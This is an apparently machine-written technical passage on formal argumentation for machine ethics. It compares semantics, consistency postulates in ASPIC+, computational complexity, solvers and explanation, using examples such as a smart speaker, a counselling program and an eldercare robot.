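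Adding also depends on the sizes of the numbers, while comparing depends only on their order. Suppose the designer writes 5 instead of 3 for the smoker's privacy. Comparing single objections still gives the same verdict, because the order of the reasons hasn't changed. Adding gives a different one, because the two housemates' combined 4 no longer outweighs the smoker's reason. If the designer chose 3 only to mean "more than 2", the assistant has no basis for adding it to anything. Adding makes sense only if someone has judged that the smoker's objection is less than twice as strong as a housemate's.

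The obvious way to find the weights is to ask people whether the assistant should keep the secret when two housemates want to know, but their answer already settles that case. The weights help only in other cases, such as when a third housemate wants to know or there is also a health risk, and only if the reasons keep the same weights there.

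## One answer, several or none: the choice of semantics

When a conflict ends in a tie because two norms have the same rank or two sets of reasons have the same weight, what a program accepts depends on the semantics its designer has chosen. Liao and colleagues note that this choice strongly affects the recommendations a machine receives, and their smart speaker is a good test case.

### One conflict under four semantics

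At the second level, where the Jiminy puts all the stakeholders' arguments into one framework, A1 (comply with the law) and A2 (protect privacy) defeat each other, as do A2 and A5 (collect data without permission). A2 also defeats A3 (report the threat), and A5 defeats A1.

The two preferred extensions are {A2, A4} and {A3, A4, A5}, where A4 establishes only that the manufacturer does business in Norway. Each extension defeats every argument outside it, so both are also stable. The grounded procedure accepts A4, which has no defeater, and then stops because A4 defeats nothing. Under grounded semantics, the speaker therefore has no duties.

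*Naive* semantics drops the requirement that a set defend itself. A naive extension is a conflict-free set to which no other argument can be added without creating a conflict. Both preferred extensions are naive, and so is {A1, A3, A4}, in which the speaker ought to comply with the law and report the threat. This third set is not admissible, because A5 defeats A1 and nothing in the set defeats A5.

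At the third level, the GDPR argument A6 can join this set and defend A1 by defeating A5. The three naive extensions are now the same as the three preferred ones, and all three are stable. The grounded extension still contains no duties.

The table also shows what happens when the Jiminy ranks the law above the users and the manufacturer.

| Semantics | Second level | Third level | With the law ranked first |
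|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | no duties | no duties | comply with the law, report the threat, comply with the GDPR |
| Preferred | two sets of duties | three sets | the same single set |
| Stable | two sets | three sets | the same single set |
| Naive | three sets | three sets | three sets |

The ranking has no effect under naive semantics. It changes which of two conflicting arguments defeats the other, but a naive extension depends only on whether they conflict. For the same reason, exceptions do not override rules. In the counselling program, one naive extension would contain the duty of silence and leave out the permission to warn the brother, although the permission defeats the duty.

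Grounded semantics has a different problem in that it can hide a dilemma. There is only one grounded extension, and it never contains incompatible duties, so the Jiminy can't find a dilemma at the second level or above. It can therefore stop at the second level and recommend nothing, without reaching the ranking that would have given the speaker an answer.

### Largest consistent sets of norms

A designer could also skip the arguments and look for the largest sets of norms that a machine can follow together. Liao and colleagues call such a set a *norm extension* and build it in two steps:

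1. Choose as many constitutive norms as possible without deriving incompatible facts.
2. Add as many regulative and permissive norms as possible, provided that the duties are compatible with the facts, with each other and with each permission. The permissions need not be compatible with each other.

They prove three results about how these sets relate to the extensions of an argumentation framework:

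- For every complete, grounded, preferred or stable extension, some norm extension yields all of its conclusions. If the extension is stable, the norm extension yields exactly the same conclusions.
- If every incompatibility runs both ways, each norm extension that keeps all the permissive norms yields the conclusions of at least one complete, one preferred and one grounded extension. They cannot prove this in general for stable extensions.
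- Naive extensions correspond one to one to norm extensions, counting only norms whose conditions hold.

The speaker's norms illustrate the first result. Without the GDPR norm, they have three largest consistent sets, two of which match the stable extensions at the second level. The third contains the norms for obeying the law and reporting the threat. It matches no stable extension because collecting data counts against obeying the law, but not the other way round.

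If every defeat is mutual and no argument defeats itself, the naive, preferred and stable extensions are the same, because any argument outside a naive extension conflicts with a member, and that member defeats it. Without rankings or one-way incompatibilities, then, preferred semantics gives the designer no more information than a list of the maximal consistent sets of norms.

Taken literally, the definitions do not support the third result when a fact contradicts a duty. Suppose the counselling program has disclosed a session that it ought to have kept secret. One naive extension contains the duty of silence but leaves out the fact of the disclosure. No norm extension matches it, because every norm extension includes all the observed facts.

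### Silence and commitment

Grounded semantics is the cautious choice because it doesn't favour either side of a tie, so nobody has to justify such a preference. But a smart speaker still has to do something when it gets no recommendation. Liao and colleagues suggest letting the machine choose when the only extension is empty. A machine with no moral reasoning of its own will then follow its ordinary program, which leaves the decision to the manufacturer that wrote it, one of the parties to the dispute.

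Under preferred and stable semantics, the agent commits to a course of action that it can defend against every objection. If there are several such courses, it has no better reason to choose one than another.

A reasoner can also be cautious about evidence, but this does not always lead to fewer conclusions. In a review of John Horty's 2012 book *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason points out that someone who refuses to use doubtful rules may have to accept conclusions that a less sceptical person would reject. For example, if the house that detects marijuana discards the evidence of recreational use as too uncertain, grounded semantics no longer leaves open whether to call the police, and the house concludes that it should not.

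### Norms in a circle

Stable semantics can fail altogether. Suppose three equally strong norms require the speaker to protect privacy, to report the threat to the authorities and to warn everyone in the house. The designer records three one-way incompatibilities:

- Protecting privacy counts against reporting.
- Reporting counts against the warning, which would alert the suspect.
- The warning counts against privacy, because it reveals what one member of the household said.

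A stable extension can contain at most one of these duties, since any two of them conflict. If it contains the duty to protect privacy, it defeats the duty to report. But it must also defeat the duty to warn, and only the duty to report does that. The other two duties lead to the same problem, so there is no stable extension. In a circle of four duties, the first and third together defeat the second and fourth, and vice versa, giving two stable extensions. Only a circle with an odd number of duties causes the failure.

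The lack of a stable extension affects the whole framework. If the speaker also has an undisputed duty to sound the alarm when it detects smoke, that duty is lost too, because no stable set includes it. The usual tests also give misleading results. Cramer and Guillaume (2019), in *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"*, point out that every argument counts as both accepted and rejected when there are no stable extensions. A program that performs every duty found in all stable extensions would then try to perform all three duties in the circle. Liao and colleagues' test would find no dilemma, because there are no extensions to compare.

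Grounded and preferred semantics handle the circle more safely. Each gives one extension, which contains the duty to sound the alarm and none of the three duties in the circle. Liao and colleagues note that the Jiminy's ranking norms can break such circles, and they suggest a newer semantics without this problem as a last resort.

*CF2* is one semantics designed for such cases. It divides a framework into groups, putting two arguments in the same group if a chain of defeats leads from each to the other. It then works through the groups in the direction of the defeats. In each group it accepts a maximal conflict-free set and removes any arguments in later groups that this set defeats. The three duties in the circle form one group, so CF2 produces three extensions with one duty each, treating the duties as tied.

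In the smart speaker case, CF2 gives the same three sets of duties as naive semantics at the second and third levels. But when the law is ranked first, CF2 gives the same single answer as the preferred, stable and grounded semantics. This is because CF2 ignores the direction of defeats only within a group. Under this ranking, no chain of defeats leads back to the arguments for complying with the law and the GDPR, so each forms its own group and comes first.

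### What people accept

Psychologists and computer scientists have tested which semantics best matches people's judgments. Cramer and Guillaume recount that Iyad Rahwan and colleagues began in 2010 with two simple frameworks, only one of which gave different results under different semantics. In that framework, two arguments attack each other and both attack a third, which attacks a fourth. Suppose Greg and Hans call each other liars, both call Irina a liar, and Irina calls Jenny a liar. Under preferred semantics, you should trust Jenny, because Irina is discredited whether Greg or Hans is right. Under grounded semantics, you should suspend judgment about all four. Preferred semantics predicted people's answers better than grounded semantics did.

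*Empirical Cognitive Study on Abstract Argumentation Semantics* (Cramer and Guillaume, 2018) added a framework with a cycle of three arguments. CF2 and related semantics now predicted participants' answers better than preferred semantics did.

Their 2019 study used twelve frameworks with three to eight arguments each, 60 arguments in all. The 61 undergraduates imagined looking for treasure on an island where some inhabitants lied. Each inhabitant named a place to dig, and some also said others were untrustworthy. Each student received six of the frameworks, with the arguments shown both in words and as a graph. The students marked every argument as "accept", "reject" or "undecided" on their own, discussed the arguments in small groups, and then gave individual answers again.

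The researchers predicted "accept" for arguments in every extension, "reject" for arguments that every extension attacks, and "undecided" for all others. For each of three of the semantics, the table gives the percentage of final answers that matched these predictions. Guessing would match 33 per cent.

| Participants | Grounded | Preferred | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 | 75.0 | 68.4 | 75.5 |
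| The 49 with mostly coherent answers | 82.8 | 75.2 | 82.2 |
| The 27 of these who departed from grounded semantics | 73.1 | 73.7 | 79.8 |

An answer was coherent if it fitted the student's other answers, for example if the student rejected an argument after accepting one that attacked it. Grounded semantics and CF2 predicted answers about equally well overall, but Cramer and Guillaume think two different strategies explain this result. Under grounded semantics, 48 of the 60 arguments are undecided, so a student who answered "undecided" whenever there was any doubt would match it almost perfectly. The 27 students in the last row gave at least one coherent answer that grounded semantics did not predict, and CF2 predicted their answers best.

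The researchers selected these 27 students because they had departed from grounded semantics, so its low score in this group is partly a result of the selection. CF2's lead over preferred semantics is better evidence. The main exception to this lead was a framework with a circle of six arguments, where preferred semantics predicted two of the judgments better.

CF2 also has a technical drawback in ASPIC+. Cramer and Guillaume warn that a program using CF2 may accept everything a strict rule requires but not the rule's conclusion. Liao and colleagues' system avoids this problem because it has no strict rules.

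The study gives little evidence of how people want a machine to handle a moral tie. The instructions included an example in which two inhabitants accused each other, and told the students to mark both arguments "undecided". This taught the students to suspend judgment when two arguments were equally strong, although it did not favour any of the six semantics in the study, which agree on that example. The students were also judging whom to believe, and someone who is undecided about a treasure can choose not to dig. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren presented formal arguments in plain English and found that people's judgments agreed with the theory in most cases, but not all.

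### Both duties, or one of the two

Suppose a rescue robot can reach only one of two drowning swimmers, and nothing favours either of them. Its norms produce two extensions, one in which it saves the first swimmer and one in which it saves the second. Horty offers two accounts of what the robot ought to do:

- It ought to do P if P is in *at least one* extension.
- It ought to do P if P is in *every* extension.

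On the first account, the robot faces a real moral dilemma, because it ought to save each swimmer but cannot save both. On the second, it has no duty to save either swimmer in particular, but it has a duty to save one or the other, because "save the first or save the second" is true in both extensions. Thomason matches the first account to credulous reasoning and the second to sceptical reasoning, and he considers both viable.

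Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, argues for the second view. He accepts that some conflicts have no solution but holds that the only duty in such a conflict is to satisfy one of the two claims. A familiar argument against dilemmas is that if the robot ought to save each swimmer, it ought to save both, yet nobody ought to do the impossible. Horty's first account avoids this conclusion because no single extension contains both rescues, so the two duties never combine. Brink has other arguments, which he thinks have firmer foundations. Thomason finds Horty's defence of dilemmas convincing and reports that Horty found cases in which Brink's theory gives the wrong conclusions.

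The second account demands more than giving no answer, because it forbids the robot to let both swimmers drown. At the third level, the smart speaker would have a duty to either report the threat or protect privacy, since every preferred extension contains one of these duties. It would not be allowed to ignore the threat and also sell the recordings. But if the two duties are exact opposites, the account gives no guidance. For example, a counselling program told to "disclose or not disclose" will comply whatever it does.

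To reproduce the second account, an ASPIC+ designer can add strict rules that derive "save one or the other" from either "save the first" or "save the second". Each preferred extension then contains a different argument for this conclusion, so the program has to check which conclusions the extensions share, not which arguments. Grounded semantics doesn't yield the shared duty under either check, because each argument depends on a rescue that the other rescue defeats. Liao and colleagues' system can't express the duty because its language has no "or".

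### What a duty leaves behind

Suppose you break a promise to meet a friend because a child needs rescuing. You did the right thing, but you still owe your friend an explanation and perhaps an apology. Some philosophers see this moral *residue* as evidence that an overridden duty remains in force. They argue that you owe an apology only if you failed to do something you were obliged to do, so the rescue cannot simply have cancelled the promise. The existence of dilemmas would likewise explain why a rescuer who can save only one of two swimmers might owe something to the other's family.

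This argument is open to doubt. A driver who injures a child through no fault of her own may also feel that she should apologise and help, although she has violated no duty. Brink's distinction between prima facie duties and duties all things considered suggests another reply. The promise gave you a prima facie duty to meet your friend, and that may be enough to explain the apology. It doesn't follow that you ought, all things considered, to have kept the promise.

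A designer who wants a machine to apologise or repair the damage needs to keep a record of the duty it did not follow. After a tie, preferred semantics provides this record, because that duty is still in another extension. If one duty outranks another, however, the lower-ranked duty may be in no extension, so neither of Horty's accounts preserves it. The designer then needs a separate norm, such as one requiring the speaker to tell its users that it has reported them, once it is safe to do so. Coleman takes this approach to the insulin case, holding that Hal may take the insulin but should compensate Carla.

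How a duty was defeated also matters. If your friend releases you from the promise, you owe no apology for staying away. In ASPIC+, the release would undercut the argument from the promise, whereas the need to rescue the child would rebut it. A program could record the kind of attack and use that record to decide whether an apology is due.

### Acting on a tie

A machine can hand all its options back to whoever or whatever normally makes the choice, as Liao and colleagues suggest. This goes further than the tie justifies, because it also allows actions that no extension supports, such as letting both swimmers drown. Horty's second account suggests handing back only the options that satisfy the shared duty. Liao and colleagues also suggest passing on the duties from a largest dilemma-free group of extensions, but this does not help the speaker. Any two of the speaker's three extensions at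 the third level contain incompatible duties, so every such group consists of a single extension and the Jiminy still has to choose one.

Choosing at random gives each swimmer an equal chance, which seems fair when their claims are equal. A random choice is harder to apply when the options are sets of duties. If the speaker picks one of its extensions at random, the probability that it has a duty to report the threat is 1/2 at the second level and 2/3 at the third. The probability rises because the GDPR norm adds an extension, even though that norm has nothing to do with reporting threats. A lottery is also a poor response to a tie that exists only because nobody has compared the two sides.

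In that situation, asking a person makes more sense, because the person may know something that breaks the tie. But the rescue robot has no time to ask, a home assistant cannot ask the smoker's partner whether to reveal the secret without revealing it, and the speaker's user may be the one planning the attack. So the designer has to decide in advance whom the machine may ask about which conflicts, and what it should do while it waits.

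Thomason makes the related point that a machine can't always act on what its alternative plans have in common, because the common part may not be a plan at all. For example, driving a patient to hospital and waiting for an ambulance may both include packing a bag, but packing a bag alone does not get the patient to hospital. He also thinks a planner should have reasons for choosing between its alternatives, so an arbitrary choice is not satisfactory either.

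A designer can supply a reason to prefer one of two conflicting claims by ranking it above the other. The ranking then resolves every later conflict of the same kind in the same way. If the two claims really are equal, the ranking is arbitrary and the same side loses every time, whereas a lottery would give each side a chance.

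## Guarantees of consistency and the cost of computing

A program can use a ranking or a lottery to settle a conflict between duties only if it has detected the conflict. Designers would therefore like to prove in advance that the program can't accept two incompatible duties without detecting that they conflict.

In 2007, Martin Caminada and Leila Amgoud proposed four *rationality postulates* for systems that build arguments from rules. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* states them for every complete extension, which covers the grounded, preferred and stable ones:

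- *Closure under subarguments:* an extension that contains an argument also contains all its subarguments.
- *Closure under strict rules:* if strict rules lead from an extension's conclusions to a further statement, that statement is also one of its conclusions.
- *Direct consistency:* no two conclusions of an extension contradict each other.
- *Indirect consistency:* no contradiction appears even after adding everything that follows from the conclusions by strict rules.

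The two kinds of consistency differ when conclusions contradict each other only after strict rules are applied. For example, "report the threat" and "keep the secret" contradict each other only when strict rules add that reporting the threat discloses the secret and keeping the secret does not disclose it.

### A conflict without an attack

Suppose one norm requires the counselling program to report threats and another requires it to keep what clients say secret. A client has made a threat and did so in a session, and both facts are axioms. Each argument in the table is named after its last step.

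| Last step | From the duty to report | From the duty of secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible norm | threat ⇒ report (R1) | said in a session ⇒ keep the secret (K1) |
| Strict rule | report → disclose (R2) | keep the secret → do not disclose (K2) |
| Transposed strict rule | disclose → do not keep the secret (R3) | do not disclose → do not report (K3) |

Without the last row, the program contains no attacks. R2 and K2 have contradictory conclusions, but both conclusions come from strict steps, which no argument can attack. R1 and K1 do not attack each other either, because the designer relied on the strict rules to express the conflict and did not record "report" and "keep the secret" as incompatible. Every semantics therefore gives a single extension containing all four arguments, whose conclusions are that the program ought to report, keep the secret, disclose and not disclose. Ranking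 the norms does not change this, because a ranking only decides which attacks succeed.

The last row adds the missing attacks. If the consequent of a strict rule is false, its antecedents cannot all be true, so a designer who accepts the rule should also accept its *transpositions*. A transposition replaces one antecedent with the negation of the consequent and concludes the negation of that antecedent. With these rules added, K3 rebuts R1 and R3 rebuts K1. If the norms are equally strong, there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the duties, which makes the dilemma visible. If the norm on reporting ranks higher, K3's attack fails and R3's succeeds, so the program accepts only the duty to report.

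*The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* shows why letting R2 and K2 attack each other directly fails, even with transposed rules. In the counselling case, if arguments could attack strict conclusions and the norms were equally strong, R1, R2, K1 and the two facts would form a stable extension. The program would then have to report, disclose and keep the secret. No two of these conclusions contradict each other directly, but the extension lacks "do not disclose", which follows strictly from keeping the secret.

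Transposition needs care when a strict rule mixes duties with facts. Suppose the rule is that reporting discloses the secret if the recipient can identify the client. One of its transpositions concludes, from "report" and "do not disclose", that the recipient cannot identify the client. If "the recipient can identify the client" is an ordinary premise, the program can then construct an argument against it from the two duties.

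This attack fails under the last-link principle because the attacking argument depends on defeasible norms and the premise it targets does not. It succeeds under the weakest-link principle because an argument is weaker only if it is weaker on both premises and rules, and the attacking argument uses no uncertain premises. One extension then contains both duties and the conclusion that nobody can identify the client. That extension satisfies all four postulates, even though the conclusion is wishful thinking. Making the observation an axiom prevents this.

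### Conditions on the ranking

Modgil and Prakken proved that ASPIC+ satisfies all four postulates if three conditions hold:

1. The strict rules include all their transpositions, or come from a logic with an equivalent property, such as classical logic.
2. The axioms do not lead to a contradiction through strict rules.
3. The ranking of arguments is *reasonable*.

A reasonable ranking places arguments made only of axioms and strict rules above all others. The strength of an argument depends only on its defeasible rules and ordinary premises. The ranking has no cycles, and if argument A ranks below argument B, then at least one of the largest uncertain parts of A also ranks below B. The last-link and weakest-link rankings both meet these conditions.

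A designer's own ranking of arguments may not guarantee consistency. Suppose she ranks arguments by their number of steps, with longer ones lower, because she thinks they are less reliable. K3 has three steps and R1 has one, so K3's attack on R1 fails. R3's attack on K1 fails for the same reason, and the program again accepts both duties, despite the transposed rules. The ranking is mistaken because it counts strict steps, which add no uncertainty.

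One-way incompatibilities also require that the statement under attack not be an axiom or the consequent of a strict rule, since no argument can attack such a statement. If a system has no strict rules or axioms, the postulates hold under any ranking.

### The Jiminy's simpler guarantee

Liao and colleagues prove that their system also satisfies the postulates, but the two about strict rules hold trivially because the system has none.

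The proof of direct consistency relies on reverse defeat, which ensures that one of any two conflicting arguments for facts or duties defeats the other, so no extension contains both.

The proof leaves out permissions, since two permissions never defeat each other. Liao and colleagues prove separately that the accepted duties are compatible with any single accepted permission. A machine can therefore use one accepted permission without violating an accepted duty, but the result doesn't guarantee that it may use two together.

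These guarantees depend on the list of incompatible statements, which the designer has to write by hand. If ten of the program's possible actions would disclose a secret and five of its duties rule out disclosure, the designer has to enter 50 incompatible pairs. In ASPIC+, fifteen strict rules would be enough, ten for the actions and five for the duties, and a program could generate the transpositions. If the designer forgets one of these pairs, the Jiminy's output still counts as consistent even if it contains that pair, because consistency here means only that no listed pair occurs.

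Some conflicts cannot be recorded in a list of conflicting pairs. Suppose a rescue robot can save any two of three swimmers but not all three. Every pair of rescues is compatible, so the list has no entry for this conflict, and the Jiminy accepts all three duties without finding a dilemma. An ASPIC+ designer can write a strict rule that saving the first and second swimmers means not saving the third. If the rule's two transpositions are included and the duties are equally strong, there are three preferred extensions, each with two rescues.

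### Why acceptance is hard to compute

Strict rules detect more conflicts, but a program still has to work out which arguments it can accept. The grounded procedure is fast relative to the number of arguments, but the other semantics can require a search through many sets. The standard results for Dung's frameworks are:

| Semantics | Is this argument in at least one extension? | Is it in every extension? |
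|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

A problem is in NP if a program can quickly check a proposed solution, even though finding one may take a long search. A problem is in coNP if a program can quickly check a proposed counterexample. A complete problem is as hard as any in its class. Every known algorithm for NP-complete and coNP-complete problems needs exponential time in the worst case.

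Π₂ᵖ is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, where even checking a proposed answer may require a search. To show that an argument is missing from some preferred extension, a program can propose an admissible set without it, but must then establish that no larger admissible set contains the proposed one. A stable extension is easier to check, because the program only has to confirm that the set is conflict-free and defeats every argument outside it. *Improved Answer-Set Programming Encodings for Abstract Argumentation* accordingly places preferred semantics among those of high complexity.

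These results measure difficulty by the number of arguments, which can be far larger than the number of norms. Suppose a situation counts as an emergency only through a chain of 30 definitions, and either of two norms can establish each link. If all their conditions hold, these 60 norms produce 2³⁰ arguments for the last conclusion, more than a billion. A loop can make the number of arguments unlimited. If heating requires a guard at the boiler and a guard requires heating, a program can repeat the loop indefinitely and build a longer argument each time. Even the fast grounded procedure helps little if a program must first list all these arguments.

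### Searching through rules instead of arguments

A program can avoid the list by working with sets of ordinary premises and defeasible rules, as Lehtonen, Wallner and Järvisalo (2020) do in *An Answer Set Programming Approach to Argumentative Reasoning in the ASPIC+ Framework*. They had already applied answer set programming directly to assumption-based argumentation in *Reasoning over Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via Direct Answer Set Programming Encodings* (2019), and that approach was considerably faster than earlier systems.

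For ASPIC+, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a set of ordinary premises and defeasible rules.
2. Derive everything that follows from them together with the axioms and strict rules.
3. Mark every premise or rule that these conclusions attack. If the chosen set attacks one of its own members, discard it.
4. Remove the marked items and check whether the remaining ones can still attack the chosen set. If they cannot, the set defends itself.

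The counselling program has two defeasible norms, so it has only four sets of norms to consider. The norm on reporting leads to "do not keep the secret", which attacks the norm on secrecy, and the norm on secrecy attacks the norm on reporting in the same way. Each norm can defend itself alone, but the two conflict when combined. The program therefore finds both sides of the dilemma without building R1 to R3 or K1 to K3. In the chain of definitions, it handles sets of at most 60 norms instead of a billion arguments. There are still 2⁶⁰ such sets, but a solver can rule out many of them at once.

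Lehtonen and colleagues show that deciding acceptance in ASPIC+ without a ranking is NP-complete, coNP-complete or Π₂ᵖ-complete, depending on the semantics. The problem stays in these classes even though the number of arguments may grow very large. In tests, their method handled systems of thousands of sentences.

Ranking the norms makes the problem harder. Two years later, Lehtonen, Wallner and Järvisalo added the elitist weakest-link ranking in *Computing Stable Conclusions under the Weakest-Link Principle in the ASPIC+ Argumentation Formalism*. Under stable semantics, this raises both credulous and sceptical acceptance to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even without strict rules. Without defeasible rules, they stay at NP and coNP respectively.

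Lehtonen and colleagues attribute the increase to rebuttals between arguments with contradictory conclusions. Without a ranking, a program only has to check whether a set of norms leads to the opposite conclusion. With a ranking, the program must also track which norms each argument uses, because the same conclusion can have both a strong argument and a weak one.

Their algorithm first solves a simplified version of the problem and then looks for a counterexample to the answer. If it finds one, it adds a constraint that excludes the error and tries again. The algorithm scales to hundreds of sentences. The drop from thousands fits the theory, although the two sets of tests are not directly comparable. A ranking can reduce the number of dilemmas a machine faces but also make it slower.

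### Norms that apply to anyone

These solvers need every norm to be free of variables, but people usually write general norms, such as "if X threatens Y, and Z is responsible for Y, warn Z". Replacing the variables with names is called *grounding*. With 300 names, this norm has 27 million grounded versions, and a norm with five variables has more than two trillion.

*Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (Diller, Gaggl and colleagues, 2025) presents ANGRY, a program that generates only the versions that can affect the result. It uses Datalog, a database query language, to find the relevant combinations of names. If only one client has made a threat, and two people are responsible for the person threatened, ANGRY needs just two versions of the norm. It also turns whatever follows strictly from the facts into new facts. Diller and colleagues prove that the conclusions under complete,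 grounded, preferred and stable semantics stay the same.

They tested ANGRY with the 2020 solver on 20 legal problems, allowing 20 minutes for grounding and another 20 for reasoning. The combination solved 16, while Arg2P, the only other system they knew of that accepts such general rules, solved 6.

They also generated random problems with between 43,200 and 655,584 basic facts. The table gives the number solved out of 20 in each group.

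| Rules | Up to 3 variables per rule | Up to 5 | Up to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 15 | 13 |
| 20 | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| 40 | 13 | 11 | 4 |
| 80 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| 160 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The number of variables in a rule affects computing time more than the number of rules does. Diller and colleagues assume that most real problems need no more than four or five variables in a rule. Even with at most three, the median grounding time on a powerful server was between 54 and 145 seconds for the problems that finished. A smart home with eight norms and a few sensor readings is a much smaller problem, but a smart home that had to search years of recordings might not be.

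ANGRY does not yet handle rankings. A designer who wants general norms, strict rules and priorities at once therefore can't simply combine these programs. The main options compare as follows:

| Design | What the designer can prove | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jiminy, with no strict rules | no listed conflict among accepted facts and duties | listing incompatible pairs by hand |
| ASPIC+ with strict rules and no ranking | all four postulates, given transposition and consistent axioms | more unresolved ties; solver tested on thousands of sentences |
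| ASPIC+ with a weakest-link ranking | the same | harder problems under stable semantics; solver tested on hundreds of sentences |
| Arguments built with full classical logic | the same, with transposition built in | building even one argument can be hard |

The last row poses the greatest risk for a machine that must act quickly. According to *Utilizing ASP for Generating and Visualizing Argumentation Frameworks* (2013), constructing a single argument from logical formulas is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so the program can run into this difficulty before it compares any arguments.

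### Working to a deadline

A self-driving car needs moral advice in less than a minute. Liao and colleagues propose running the Jiminy's four levels as an *anytime algorithm*, a procedure that can be interrupted at any moment and gives better answers the longer it runs.

Starting at the lowest level saves time because each added argument doubles the number of sets that might be extensions. If we leave out the observed facts, the smart speaker example has 10 candidate sets at the first level, 32 at the second, 64 at the third and 256 once the Jiminy adds its two ranking arguments. Good solvers do not examine every candidate, so running times need not grow this fast. The second and third levels also keep all earlier arguments and defeats, so a program can build on its previous work.

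The speaker example exposes a weakness in the proposal. An anytime algorithm should have an answer ready when the deadline comes, but the Jiminy makes a recommendation only at a level without dilemmas. The speaker faces dilemmas at each of the first three levels, so if time runs out at any of them, it has no recommendation. It also doesn't get steadily closer to one, since the third level has more dilemmas than the second. The designer has to add a fallback, such as a safe default action.

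Liao and colleagues also let a time-critical machine restrict which options it checks for dilemmas, for instance to those required by its most urgent norms. This shortens the check but not the search for extensions, which takes most of the computation. The restricted list must also include everything incompatible with an option on it. In the speaker's case, a chain of incompatibilities connects all five options, so a list that includes any one of them must include them all.

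A car might do better to apply the ranking norms at once and use grounded semantics. With the law ranked first, this gives the speaker the same duties as the slower semantics, and the procedure is fast once the program has its arguments. But the machine would favour some stakeholders over others even when the lower levels could have settled the conflict without a ranking.

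## What the argumentation adds: explanations, built systems and simpler methods

A car that ranks the law first and takes the quickest answer could get the same answer from a prioritized list of rules. Supporters of argumentation usually reply that people want reasons as well as a recommendation, and that the arguments and defeats already contain those reasons.

### Tracing a verdict

Suppose the smart speaker of Liao and colleagues has reported its users, after its Jiminy put the law above both the users and the manufacturer. One of the users asks why. A program can answer by starting at the argument for reporting and working back through the defeats:

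1. The recordings point to a threat, and the users' own norms require the speaker to report threats (A3).
2. The only argument against reporting is the one for protecting the users' privacy (A2).
3. The argument for complying with the law (A1) defeats A2, because the law outranks the users when the data point to a threat.
4. A2 and the argument for collecting data without permission (A5) both attack A1, but they come from lower-ranked stakeholders, so neither attack succeeds.

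The same trace shows why a recommendation was rejected. If the user asks why the speaker did not protect her privacy, steps 3 and 4 give the reason.

A shorter explanation, such as "the law required it", would have misled her about whose norm led to the report. The trace also lets her deny that the recordings show a threat, ask why obeying the law excludes protecting her privacy, or object to the norm that ranks the law above her.

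Without a ranking, the trace is less helpful. A3 is accepted in one preferred extension because A1 defeats A2, and rejected in another because A2 defeats A1. Each trace shows that the speaker can defend an action against every objection, but not why the speaker chose it over the other. If a lottery or a person broke the tie, the explanation has to include that too.

### An eldercare robot

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) adds explanations of this kind to an existing design for an eldercare robot. The robot has six possible actions, such as reminding a patient to take medication, charging its battery or notifying an overseer. It rates how far each action satisfies or violates seven duties, then sorts the actions using a principle learned from ethicists' judgments.

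In their example, the robot has reminded a patient to take her medication and she has refused. Its battery is full. Four actions satisfy at least one duty:

| Action | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for another task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
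| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The principle has ten clauses, each a list of minimum differences between two actions. Under the seventh clause, one action is preferable to another if it does at least one degree better at preventing harm and is not too much worse on certain other duties. Warning does two degrees better than charging at preventing harm. It is one degree worse on both readiness and autonomy, which the clause allows, so the robot prefers warning.

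The argumentation version uses assumption-based argumentation, the simpler framework in which arguments attack only assumptions. For each of the four actions, the program contains an assumption that the action's effects on the duties are acceptable. If one action is preferable to another under some clause, the program builds an argument against the assumption for the other action. This produces ten arguments and a single extension, in which the robot warns the patient. Nothing attacks the argument for warning. The program rejects charging because an accepted argument, based on the effects of warning and the seventh clause, attacks it.

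This explanation gives the clause but no reason for it. A nurse who asks why preventing harm should count for more than readiness would need to see the ethicists' cases from which the robot learned the clause. The learning program guarantees only that the principle agrees with all of those cases.

Liao, Anderson and Anderson set out to prove that the argumentation recommends exactly the actions that the robot could already put first in its sorted list. Argumentation would then explain the robot's choice without changing which actions it can choose, and a log of the sorting program's comparisons would contain much the same information. The proof assumes that the first action in the list is at least as good as every other. If action A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, a list can still begin with one of them, but the argumentation accepts none.

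Argumentation adds more when the robot's observations conflict. Suppose the robot registers "low battery", "fully charged" and "battery abnormal" together. The original design treats all observations as facts, so it can't detect the conflict. The extended version has two rules: a low battery is not fully charged, and a fully charged battery is not low if it is working normally. Since the battery is abnormal, the second rule doesn't apply. The program therefore accepts "low battery", rejects "fully charged", and can show which observation led to this result.

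The robot then rates charging at 2 for readiness instead of 1. The paper states that the rules for comparing actions stay the same, but by its own numbers there is one more. The ninth clause now favours charging over looking for another task, while the fourth still favours the opposite, so the two arguments attack each other. The recommendation doesn't change, since warning still beats both.

Liao, Anderson and Anderson cite an empirical finding that justifications change users' attitudes towards a system more than other kinds of explanation, such as a trace of the program's steps. This doesn't show that justifications help users, because an explanation that makes people trust a wrong verdict also changes their attitudes. A better test would include some verdicts based on faulty norms and measure whether the explanations help people find the fault.

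### Norms that conflict only at certain times

The robot chooses one action at a time. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Argumentation-based Reasoning about Plans, Maintenance Goals and Norms*, apply argumentation to whole plans. Their example is a program that advises a rescue team after an earthquake. It has two goals, to run a hospital from time step 5 to 8 and to set up a camp for survivors by step 15. It also has three norms:

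- Do not build a shelter within three steps of detecting shocks.
- Stop distributing water for two steps once there are signs of contamination.
- Do not stop distributing water within three steps of building a shelter.

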